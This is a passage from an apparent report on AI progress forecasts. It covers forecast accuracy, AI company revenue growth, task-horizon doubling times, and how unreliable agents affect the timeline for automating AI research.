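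In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on other questions) missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. But AI has improved unusually fast at mathematics, so this miss doesn't show that forecasts about other work were equally wrong.

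Revenue is a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks or model names. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of the increase in the growth rate came from Anthropic, which had been growing faster all along, becoming a larger share of the total, so total growth could speed up even if no company's growth did.

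In March 2025, Anthropic predicted AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. This is the most ambitious official forecast, and its deadline is near. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is sceptical of it. Models have proved major theorems since the forecast, but none of the models Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

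### Would unreliable models delay the forecast events?

The timeline for an event depends partly on the success rate it requires. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 2.45 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. With Greenblatt's doubling time of 170 days, models would reach any given task length at 80% about 14 months later than at 50%. With the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November, the delay would be about nine months. If work inside companies requires benchmark horizons 33 times as long, as Naam's comparison suggests, that adds five doublings, or another 18 months at 3.6 months each. These delays assume that the gaps stay the same size as models improve, which nobody has shown.

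AI can speed up research without being reliable enough to automate it fully. Researchers can check an agent's work, discard the failures and keep an idea that succeeds once in ten attempts. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but still attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Poor reliability therefore hasn't prevented a speed-up, though it may have limited its size.

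Full automation is different because nobody is left to catch mistakes. Greenblatt expected research engineering to be automated about two years after models reached 80% success on month-long benchmark tasks, and AI to be capable of all AI research three to 18 months after that. Models need part of that time to become able to handle work that benchmarks leave out, so a forecast that treats the 80% threshold as full automation would give too early a date.

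Dividing a project into parts could reduce the need for long horizons. Cotra suggested in March that once agents consistently complete 80-hour tasks, some could manage a large project and assign parts to others, though she doubted that this would fully work. If a project has ten parts and an agent has an independent 80% chance of completing each, all ten succeed only 11% of the time. If a checker catches every failure and allows up to three attempts at each part, the chance rises to 92%.

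However, a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. In METR's tests, all six runs at a task usually ended the same way, and GPT-6.2 Astra repeated most of its mistakes when Google DeepMind asked it the same easy questions several times. If an agent always fails the same part of a project, retrying does not help, and a person has to do that part. The agent could do most of a research team's work and still be unable to run the project alone.
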